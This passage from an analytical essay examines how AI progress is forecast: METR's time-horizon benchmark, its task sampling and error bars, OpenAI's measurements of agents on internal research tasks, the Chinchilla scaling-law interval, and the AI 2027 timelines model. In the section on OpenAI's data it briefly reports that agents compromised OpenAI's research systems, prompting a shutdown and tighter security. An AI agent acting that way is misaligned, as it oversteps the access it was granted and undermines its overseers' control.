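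Another of his objections is that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from METR's method. Goel took only each model's overall accuracy, ignored which tasks it had solved, and still got a nearly straight line on the logarithmic chart. Several people tested this in the comments:

- A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a different one and still found exponential growth. The employee's explanation was that task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate.
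- Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length. The error bars became wider, but the trend was similar.
- A third removed the shortest tasks. The success rate still fell by almost the same amount for each doubling of task length (0.076 instead of 0.072), although length now explained only 51% of the variation in success instead of 83%. A METR author replied that a narrower range of lengths would lower that percentage even if the relationship were real.

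Goel accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter, but still worried about the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities. That seems right. The trend isn't automatic either, since it would have broken if the models' overall scores had stopped rising.

METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but models soon caught up with those too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR could therefore say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

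The January revision also shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the slope, even when nobody cheats. It shortened the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, from 109 days to 89. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

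### Whose working time sets the scale

The human times on METR's chart also come from a sample, which Witkin considers the worst part of the benchmark. METR recruited 140 people for its main collection of software tasks, mostly through its employees' professional networks. The time horizon study used 97 of those tasks and 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also paid bonuses for fast and successful work. Witkin concludes that METR can't generalise from so few people to software engineers as a whole.

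He is right that the sample is too small and unusual to show how long a typical engineer would take. For a forecast, though, it matters more whether the error depends on the length of the task. If everyone in the sample took twice as long as a typical engineer on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would be unchanged.

Suppose METR got the human times right for the shortest tasks but overestimated them for the longest by a factor of 2.3, the spread between people that ErnestScribbler found in METR's data, with the error growing steadily in between. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. The true range would be 12.1 doublings, so the true doubling time would be about 10% longer, 228 days instead of 207. This is why Kwa thinks errors in the human times can't affect the long-run trend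 much.

The defence is weaker for recent trends. Going from one hour to 16 hours is only four doublings. If METR overestimated the length of the 16-hour tasks by a factor of 2.3 and got the one-hour tasks right, the true gain would be 2.8 doublings, and the true doubling time would be 43% longer than measured. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

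The error could also go the other way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, as ErnestScribbler suspects it may have, those tasks would take an ordinary engineer longer than METR recorded, and the AIs would have improved faster than the chart suggests. METR could settle this by releasing data on which tester attempted each task. METR also left out the times of people who failed a task, partly because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler found that taking those times into account lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%.

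Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raise a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They argue that no sample of testers could settle the scale, because the time a task takes depends on details such as the length of the passage whose words are being counted. Someone could put together one reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks that take 30 seconds on average and another set that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might score 50% on both. Its horizon would then differ by a factor of 40 depending on who chose the tasks. They also object that METR tested only software work, on which companies had probably focused their training.

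METR's own findings support much of this. When it applied the same method to other fields, the horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also cites an OpenAI test in which models did no worse on expensive freelance jobs than on cheap ones, even though expensive jobs presumably take longer, and he doesn't know why.

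Kwa also admits that METR, like most benchmark builders, mostly writes tasks that AIs can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Because tasks that nobody expects an AI to solve soon rarely get in, progress on these benchmarks will tend to look faster than progress on everything people do.

These are strong reasons not to say that an AI "can do anything that takes a person two hours", but weaker reasons to reject the trend, because horizons have also grown exponentially, at different rates, in most of the other fields METR examined. Marcus and Davis themselves mock forecasts of rapid progress by pointing to AIs that couldn't count the letter *r* in "strawberry". That is a single example, chosen because the AIs failed, and it doesn't show how fast AI is improving. A sceptic would make a better case by choosing a set of weak skills in advance and recording how fast they improve.

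### Tasks that a program can mark

Nearly all the tasks in METR's original suite had to have an answer that a program could mark. The essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* compares predicting powerful AI from these tasks to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. It argues that the marking requirement makes AI look better than it is, for two reasons. Such problems tend to be easier, because people usually know what a correct answer looks like only when a problem is close to what they already understand. Companies can also train models on them, because a program that marks answers can also provide the rewards used in training.

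Kwa agrees with much of the second reason. He writes that a test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance, and that this is hard for a small organisation.

The essay's critics reply that this affects the level more than the trend. Models have improved at a similar pace on METR's messier tasks, which is weak evidence for this view. Witkin adds that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made that its main result. That figure is a good reason to doubt the level, but a single success rate doesn't measure how fast models are improving.

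METR's November 2026 report tries to fill the gap. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to do work that depends on judgment, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical of rapid transformation, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. The results give sceptics their first good measurements, but METR would have to repeat the tasks with later models to show whether judgment is improving slowly or just started from a low level.

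### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Work that people give to AI agents should be a better sample than tasks written for a test. In September 2026 OpenAI described how it measures agents' performance on such work. An AI classifier reads the sessions in which OpenAI's researchers use agents, estimates how long a human would have taken over each task, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI updated the figures in November, and Naam used them in *The Real World vs the Graphs* for his estimate of a 16-minute 80% horizon. His nine-minute figure for Google comes from a similar chart that Google published.

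OpenAI's sample is selective too. It includes only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, so work with no clear right answer is still missing. It also leaves out tasks that researchers didn't think worth giving to an agent. In the September data, a success could include human help, and a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. All of this could make agents look better than they are.

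The mix of tasks can also change over time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large because success rates vary widely by type of task. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

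Suppose researchers gave agents only those first two kinds of work. If monitoring rose from 30% of the tasks to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 52% even if the agents did not improve. The success rate could just as easily understate improvement, if researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them.

Naam's comparison needs the same scrutiny. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and says this doesn't change his main conclusions. The adjustment is reasonable, because METR removes faulty tasks from its own suite. It also narrows the gap he is arguing for. But he describes no such adjustment for Google, so part of the difference between 16 minutes and nine may come from the method.

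The other side of Naam's comparison is also an estimate. He uses a rule of thumb that converts ECI scores into time horizons, which gives about nine hours (33 times 16 minutes) and about six hours (41 times nine minutes). The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart itself is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

The two sides may also count hours differently. METR counts the time a skilled newcomer would need, which can be ten times as long as for someone who knows the code. OpenAI says only that its hours are the time a human would take. If it means one of its own researchers, a tenfold difference in units would shrink the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. Naam knows about this difference and correctly replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold, but the difference could still account for most of each gap.

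His more important claim is that the gap is growing. He bases it on the period from June to October 2026, when OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. Four months is a short window, because with a four-month doubling time the horizon should have doubled only once, and METR's usual measurement error is as large as one doubling. The period was also unusual. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused some training for two weeks. It then required tighter security for work on its newest model. These changes may have slowed the models' improvement or made the agents' tools less reliable for a while.

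The results are more mixed over OpenAI's longer period. OpenAI's published success rates for March and October allow a rough estimate of the horizons, using METR's logistic curve and approximate midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
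| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's agents improved at about the pace METR's chart would suggest when measured at 50% success, but they hardly improved at 80%, as Naam says. The results differ because the agents gained more on longer tasks, so the curve of success rate against task length became flatter as it rose.

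However, the 80% figure is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months. The 50% horizon would have moved by only about five minutes. Kwa gives a similar warning about METR's own 80% horizons, which aren't independent of the 50% ones because both come from the same two-parameter curve. OpenAI divides its tasks into more than these two length groups, and a fit to all of them would be more stable.

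The choice of success rate therefore matters as much as the choice of months. Naam has a good reason to prefer 80%, because an agent that fails half the time has limited use for anyone who has to check its work. But a reader who saw only the 50% results would conclude that real research was keeping up with the benchmarks.

Naam also leaves out Anthropic almost entirely, because it hasn't published comparable data. He calls not publishing it irresponsible for a company that says it will soon double the pace of AI progress. The real-world evidence therefore doesn't include the company whose models topped the public rankings. Google has published figures for only one period, which is enough to measure the gap but not to tell whether it is growing.

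### When the gap stays the same and when it grows

Most of these criticisms concern the level of a measurement. If the gap between a benchmark and real work stays constant, it only delays the forecast date, and the delay is easy to calculate:

$$\text{delay} = \log_2(\text{gap}) \times \text{doubling time}$$

A 33-fold gap delays the forecast date by 20 months if the doubling time is four months, and by just under three years if it is seven months. A forecaster who has ignored the gap should make the date later but can keep the trend.

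A growing gap is a bias in the slope. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the gap doubles every twelve, the real horizon doubles only every six:

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{real}}} = \frac{1}{D_{\text{benchmark}}} - \frac{1}{D_{\text{gap}}}$$

If the gap also doubled every four months, real work wouldn't improve at all, however impressive the chart became.

The next table shows how this difference changes the date at which AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people 167 hours. Its projections start in October 2026. The nine-hour starting point is Naam's benchmark-based figure for OpenAI, and the 16-minute one is his figure for its real work.

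| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 4 months | March 2028 |
| 16 minutes | 4 months | November 2029 |
| 16 minutes | 6 months | June 2031 |
| 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The 20-month difference between the first two rows comes from a constant gap. The last row uses the fragile estimate from OpenAI's figures and shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on the slope.

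A few more measurements by the same method would help settle this. Someone who expects rapid progress could predict that the gap at OpenAI, by Naam's method, will still be below 50-fold at the end of 2027, while someone who thinks benchmarks are becoming a worse guide to real work could predict that it will be above 100-fold. Both would have to fix the success rate, the adjustments and the mix of tasks in advance, because OpenAI's figures for 2026 can already support either side depending on these choices.

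## Checking whether the differences exceed the error bars

A forecaster can state a claim precisely, use a fair sample of models and tasks, and still be misled by noise. METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice the previous record. As Lee objected, the jump might not have been real, because the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To check a claim like this, the reader needs to know which errors the bars include and whether the same errors affected both models, as well as whether the bars overlap.

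### How METR calculates an interval

METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. Another way to write its logistic formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

with the same symbols as before. METR finds the values of the 50% horizon *h* and the slope β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 in a family. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate the result. Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

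$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% success, the bracket is one quarter. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. A curve that shallow would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

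The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates the collection of new data by drawing repeatedly from the data an analyst already has. METR's version works in levels:

1. Draw about 80 families at random from the original ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and then attempts within each chosen task.
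3. Recalculate the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.

The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many repetitions. It shows roughly how much the result might have changed if METR had written different tasks of the same kinds.

METR starts with families because repeated attempts at a task aren't independent evidence. If they were, and the fitted curves were correct, an AI's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, eight attempts carry only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and an analyst who treated all eight as independent would draw error bars that were far too small.

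### Why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide

The range from 5 to 66 hours covers about 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. It extends further above the 12-hour estimate (2.5 doublings) than below it (1.3 doublings).

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of success on those. No task was long enough to make Opus 4.6 fail almost every time, so the data only weakly limited how long its horizon could be. A bootstrap sample that leaves out a few of its failures can put the horizon well beyond 30 hours.

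When models have solved nearly all of an ordinary benchmark, a real improvement may hardly show in their scores. Lee's example is MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores can't rise much further. On METR's chart, by contrast, a small improvement can look enormous. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was about 14.5 hours before METR corrected its curve fitting, to 8 or 20 hours.

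To stay ahead of the models, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could spare the weeks. Kinniment and colleagues added far longer tasks in November, but Newsroom America describes the task lengths as estimated, and estimates are usually noisier than timed attempts.

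METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, so a forecaster should treat them as lower limits, as METR did when it reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. Entering exactly 16 hours in a trend line would make progress look too slow if the true figure was higher, and leaving the model out would discard evidence that progress had continued. Statisticians call such observations censored. To fit a trend to them, they calculate how probable a value above the limit would be under each possible trend. Here even the limit is uncertain, because the interval Metavert gives for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours.

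### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap covers the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of error. It doesn't cover the choice of curve, the possibility that a company trained on published tasks, or errors in the human completion times. In March 2026 Alexander Barry tested all three for METR. He concentrated on Opus 4.6 because the estimate for the model closest to the suite's upper limit depends most on the analyst's assumptions.

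| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| The same slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

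The second row is the strangest, because Barry improved the model's results by removing its failures on short tasks, yet its 50% horizon fell by a quarter. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. A failure on a task where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as heavily in the fit as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. The fitting program therefore makes the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

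Barry tried about a dozen other curves and averages. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He also checked how well each curve predicted a model's results on a family of tasks he left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. This is some evidence that METR's standard estimate is too high, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how capable the model is.

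Models could also have been trained on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite and include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Removing the public tasks usually moved a model's 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Barry notes that Opus 4.6 seems to do particularly well on optimisation problems, such as those in RE-Bench, but he suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can move a model's horizon.

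A few tasks accounted for most of the apparent jump. The previous record holder, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours. If removing the public tasks changed that figure by no more than 10%, Opus 4.6's lead would shrink from 100% to between 9% and 33%.

Errors in the human times are the hardest to correct. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Noise like this makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if METR overestimated its length.

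A simple remedy is to count every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding as much noise as he thought the task lengths already contained raised Opus 4.6's horizon by 0% to 150%, which implies that removing the original noise would lower it by 0% to 60%.

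All these results are inside METR's interval, though the one in the last row of the table is barely inside. Most are below the 12-hour estimate, so the lower part of the interval deserves more weight. Later evidence weakly supports this. Faisal reported that the best models in November 2026 could finish tasks about a work week long. Counting back nine months from 40 hours, with a doubling every four months, gives 8.4 hours in February. The November tasks were different, so the agreement may be partly luck.

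Even the full correction, from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, is only 1.2 doublings, which would delay a forecast date by about five months at a four-month doubling time. Corrections can also raise an estimate. Noise in the task lengths makes 80% horizons too short, so anyone who considers 80% the more useful standard should expect the model to be somewhat better than METR reported.

Changing the curve can also move an estimate outside its original interval. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for difficulty staying flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the estimates for some AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Their curves nearly matched the shared-slope curve for the strongest AIs, so this error mostly affects the middle of the chart, around the time of GPT-4.

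### How to compare two models

The difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap and their errors are independent. Suppose one model has a horizon of two hours and another has four, each with an error of one doubling in either direction. The intervals run from one to four hours and from two to eight, and they would stop overlapping only if the models were two doublings apart. Independent errors partly cancel, however, so the error in the difference is 1.4 doublings. These models are only one doubling apart, so their difference is not significant, but a gap between 1.4 and 2 doublings would be, even though the intervals would still overlap.

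The errors aren't independent either, because both models attempted the same tasks. If METR happened to include several tasks that are easier than their human times suggest, both horizons will be too long, and the ratio between them may hardly change. The formula for the variance of a difference takes this into account:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)$$

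Here *a* and *b* are the logarithms of the two horizons. The last term is their covariance, which measures how far their errors go together. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended comparing models question by question for this reason. He found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the questions of several popular benchmarks. If the errors in METR's horizons had similar correlations, the comparison between the two-hour and four-hour models would look like this:

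| Correlation between the errors | 95% interval for the ratio of horizons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 to 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 to 3.4 |

Only the last row excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean the models were equally capable. All three rows have the same measurements and the same overlap.

The reader can't recover the correlation from METR's chart, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. But METR publishes its raw data and code, so anyone can run a paired version. In each repetition, the analyst gives both models the same random draw of task families and tasks, refits both curves and records the ratio of the horizons. The middle 95% of these ratios is the interval for the ratio. If it excludes 1, the difference between the models is larger than the error from the choice of tasks.

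A paired comparison has to include the tasks on which the newer model could have done worse. Barry's list of public tasks compares Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.5, only on those that Opus 4.5 didn't always complete, so it leaves out tasks on which Opus 4.6 could have done worse but not better.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Research question ("which does worse") | 0% | 0% |
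| Symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| Train a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on five of the six tasks listed and worse on none. If the two models were equally likely to win each task, Opus 4.6 would win all five tasks without a tie about 3% of the time. But the list would be a poor test of whether the jump was real, though it explains the jump well. Barry compiled it to find out where the gain came from, so he left out the tasks on which Opus 4.5 had a perfect score, where Opus 4.6 could only tie or lose. On three of the listed tasks, Opus 4.5 had scored zero, so Opus 4.6 couldn't do worse. Four of the five wins also come from RE-Bench, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

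Pairing helps less once both models solve nearly every task, because a task that both always complete doesn't show which model is better. It would therefore be of limited help in comparing the newest models on METR's old suite.

Enthusiasts can ignore overlapping intervals, and people who expect slow progress can misread them as evidence of a stall. If a new model's interval overlaps with the old one's, the data may be too weak to show an improvement, but the overlap doesn't show that there was none. Showing a stall requires an interval for the difference that is narrow and close to zero. An interval of 0.75 to 5.3 for the ratio is consistent with both a stall and a fivefold improvement.

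### Why the highest score is probably too high

The highest of several noisy scores usually belongs to a model that is both good and lucky. With METR's usual error, the best of four equally capable models looks about 1.4 times better than it is. This bias grows with the number of models, to about 1.7 times for the best of ten and 1.9 times for the best of twenty, if their errors are independent.

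The bias also grows with the size of the errors, and METR's errors grew as models approached the end of the suite. If the error rises to a factor of four in each direction, the best of four equal models will look 2.1 times better than it is, instead of 1.4 times. That would add about half a doubling (two months at a four-month doubling time) to the apparent progress at the end of the chart, where people look for signs of acceleration.

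The best remedy is to test the record holder again on new tasks, because its luck is unlikely to repeat. Until then, a forecaster can combine the measurement with the trend's prediction, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of six hours two months earlier, so a forecaster who assumed a four-month doubling time would have expected 8.5 hours from Opus 4.6. If models typically fall within a factor of two of the trend, the measurement gets less than a quarter of the weight, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is on average nearly twice as wide as that. The combined estimate is then about nine hours. This is a sensible way to estimate one model's horizon, but it assumes that the trend is right, so it is a bad test of whether the trend has changed.

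The same bias affects any result chosen after the fact for being the highest or lowest. A company may try ten versions of a scaffold and report the highest score. A sceptic may look through twenty benchmarks and cite the one on which models improved least, and that result is probably too low.

### Why a trend can be clearer than any point on it

ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times and never moved the doubling time by more than 10%, even though single measurements are this imprecise. A trend uses many measurements, and errors that differ from model to model tend to cancel. Measuring over a longer period also helps, because an error of one doubling is large compared with a single year's progress but small compared with six years' progress.

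If each measurement has an independent error of *w* doublings in either direction, the error in the slope is

$$\text{error in doublings per year} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where *x* is each model's release date in years and *x̄* is the average date. Take twelve models spread evenly over six years, with errors of one doubling each and a true doubling time of seven months. The formula gives a 95% range of about 6.4 to 7.7 months for the fitted doubling time. With six models spread over a single year, the range would be about 4 to 23 months. The individual measurements are equally good in both cases.

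Kwa and colleagues reported a wider range for their own twelve models, 166 to 240 days, or about 5.5 to 7.9 months. A wider range is expected because real models don't fall exactly on a line and their errors aren't independent. Averaging over models also doesn't remove an error that affects all of them, such as human times that are more inflated for longer tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same contrast when they tested their curves against the shared-slope one. They compared the two methods' predictions on the same held-out results, treating each of the 79 task families as one observation. For most individual AIs, the interval for the difference included zero. The evidence for the new curves became clear only when they pooled all 26 AIs. A critic who cited one AI with no significant difference would be wrong to conclude that the new method made no difference overall.

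### When error bars are far too small

An interval can also be much too narrow because the analyst left out a source of uncertainty or calculated the interval incorrectly. The AI 2027 timelines model left out uncertainty by fixing some parameters at a single value. The best-known calculation error of this kind in AI is in the Chinchilla scaling law.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how a company should divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, answered the question in three ways. The third was to fit a formula for the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

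$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *D* is the number of tokens, the pieces of words in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants to estimate. These constants determine how fast the number of parameters should grow with computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.45, with an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

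Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues checked that interval in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024). DeepMind hadn't released its data, so they reconstructed about 240 data points from a chart in its paper. Their interval was about 0.05 wide, some fifty times wider than the original. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the original interval would have required 2,500 times as much data. DeepMind would have had to train over 600,000 models, and it had probably trained fewer than 500.

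The narrow interval also fell outside the ranges that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for their first two methods, and the published formula fitted the reconstructed data badly. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, they got an exponent of about 0.51, which agreed with the other two methods. The published constants implied that a model with Chinchilla's training budget should be trained on about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the refitted ones implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

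One of the original researchers later explained that the program fitting the formula had stopped too early. This would also account for the tiny interval, because if every bootstrap refit stops soon after it starts, they all produce nearly the same estimates. A reader could have suspected a problem from the number of models and the width of the interval, without DeepMind's data or code.

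## Checking the shape of the curve: the AI 2027 timelines model

Error bars around a trend don't account for the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong kind of curve. On a logarithmic chart, a forecaster can extend the same measurements along a straight line, one that bends upwards or one that levels off. In a long forecast, this choice can matter more than the noise in the data. A reader can test the choice by writing out the equation, trying absurd starting values, fitting a rival curve to the same data, running the model backwards and checking that the published chart came from the model. Critics have run all of these tests on the timelines model behind AI 2027, and its makers have replied at length.

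### The model of April 2025

AI 2027 tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it, although their median dates were later. An appendix, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast.

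The simpler of the appendix's two methods extends METR's chart of time horizons at 80% success. It starts in spring 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a 40% to 45% probability to a constant doubling time and about the same to superexponential growth, which they modeled as each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They gave the small remainder to growth that slows down.

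The two main forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, while Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the differences between METR's tasks and real work. The model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and sped up progress along the way because AI would help with the research. It ran many simulations with randomly drawn inputs, but every run used a starting horizon of exactly 15 minutes and a reduction of exactly 10%.

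### Why the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months

The appendix described its superexponential curve in words but gave no equation. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked out the equation and went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, the time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

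$$t_n = T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = T\,\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

As *n* grows, 0.9 to the power *n* shrinks to nothing. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time:

$$t_\infty = \frac{T}{0.1} = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

Solving the series for the horizon after *t* months gives

$$H(t) = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.6}$$

where the exponent is log 2 divided by log 0.9. At 45 months, in January 2029, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that the formula stops making sense. When titotal asked it for the horizon in 2030, the answer was −2542 − 11372*i*, which is partly an imaginary number.

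The next table compares this curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, leaving out any help from AI with the research.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| April 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| April 2028 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| January 2029 | 256 hours | infinite |

The curves differ by only a fifth after a year, and don't differ by a factor of two, METR's usual measurement error, until November 2026. Early data could therefore show whether the 4.5-month pace was about right, but could hardly show whether that pace was changing.

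Under this curve, the disagreement about thresholds also has little effect on the forecast date. The curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months after 29 months and Lifland's threshold of 10 years after 37. An 80-fold difference in the requirement therefore moves the date by less than eight months, compared with 28 months if the doubling time were constant.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

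The formula for the 45 months doesn't include the starting horizon, so an AI that could only do nanosecond-long tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do hour-long tasks. The Reddit user mambo-12345 tested this in the full simulation by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

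The change adds almost 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve, they delay the 1.5-month horizon by only 15 months. The median moved a long way because about half of the simulations didn't use that curve.

Lifland replied in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that the test changes the starting time horizon but wrongly keeps the initial doubling time the same. He thinks the doubling time depends on how capable the AI is, so a much less capable AI should start with a much longer one, which shifts the whole curve to the right. By his rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach a 15-minute horizon.

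This answers the absurd result well, but it commits Lifland to more than the original model did. If the doubling time depends on the horizon, the same curve should also describe how the horizon grew from a few seconds to 15 minutes, and METR has data on that.

### Whether a time horizon should ever be infinite

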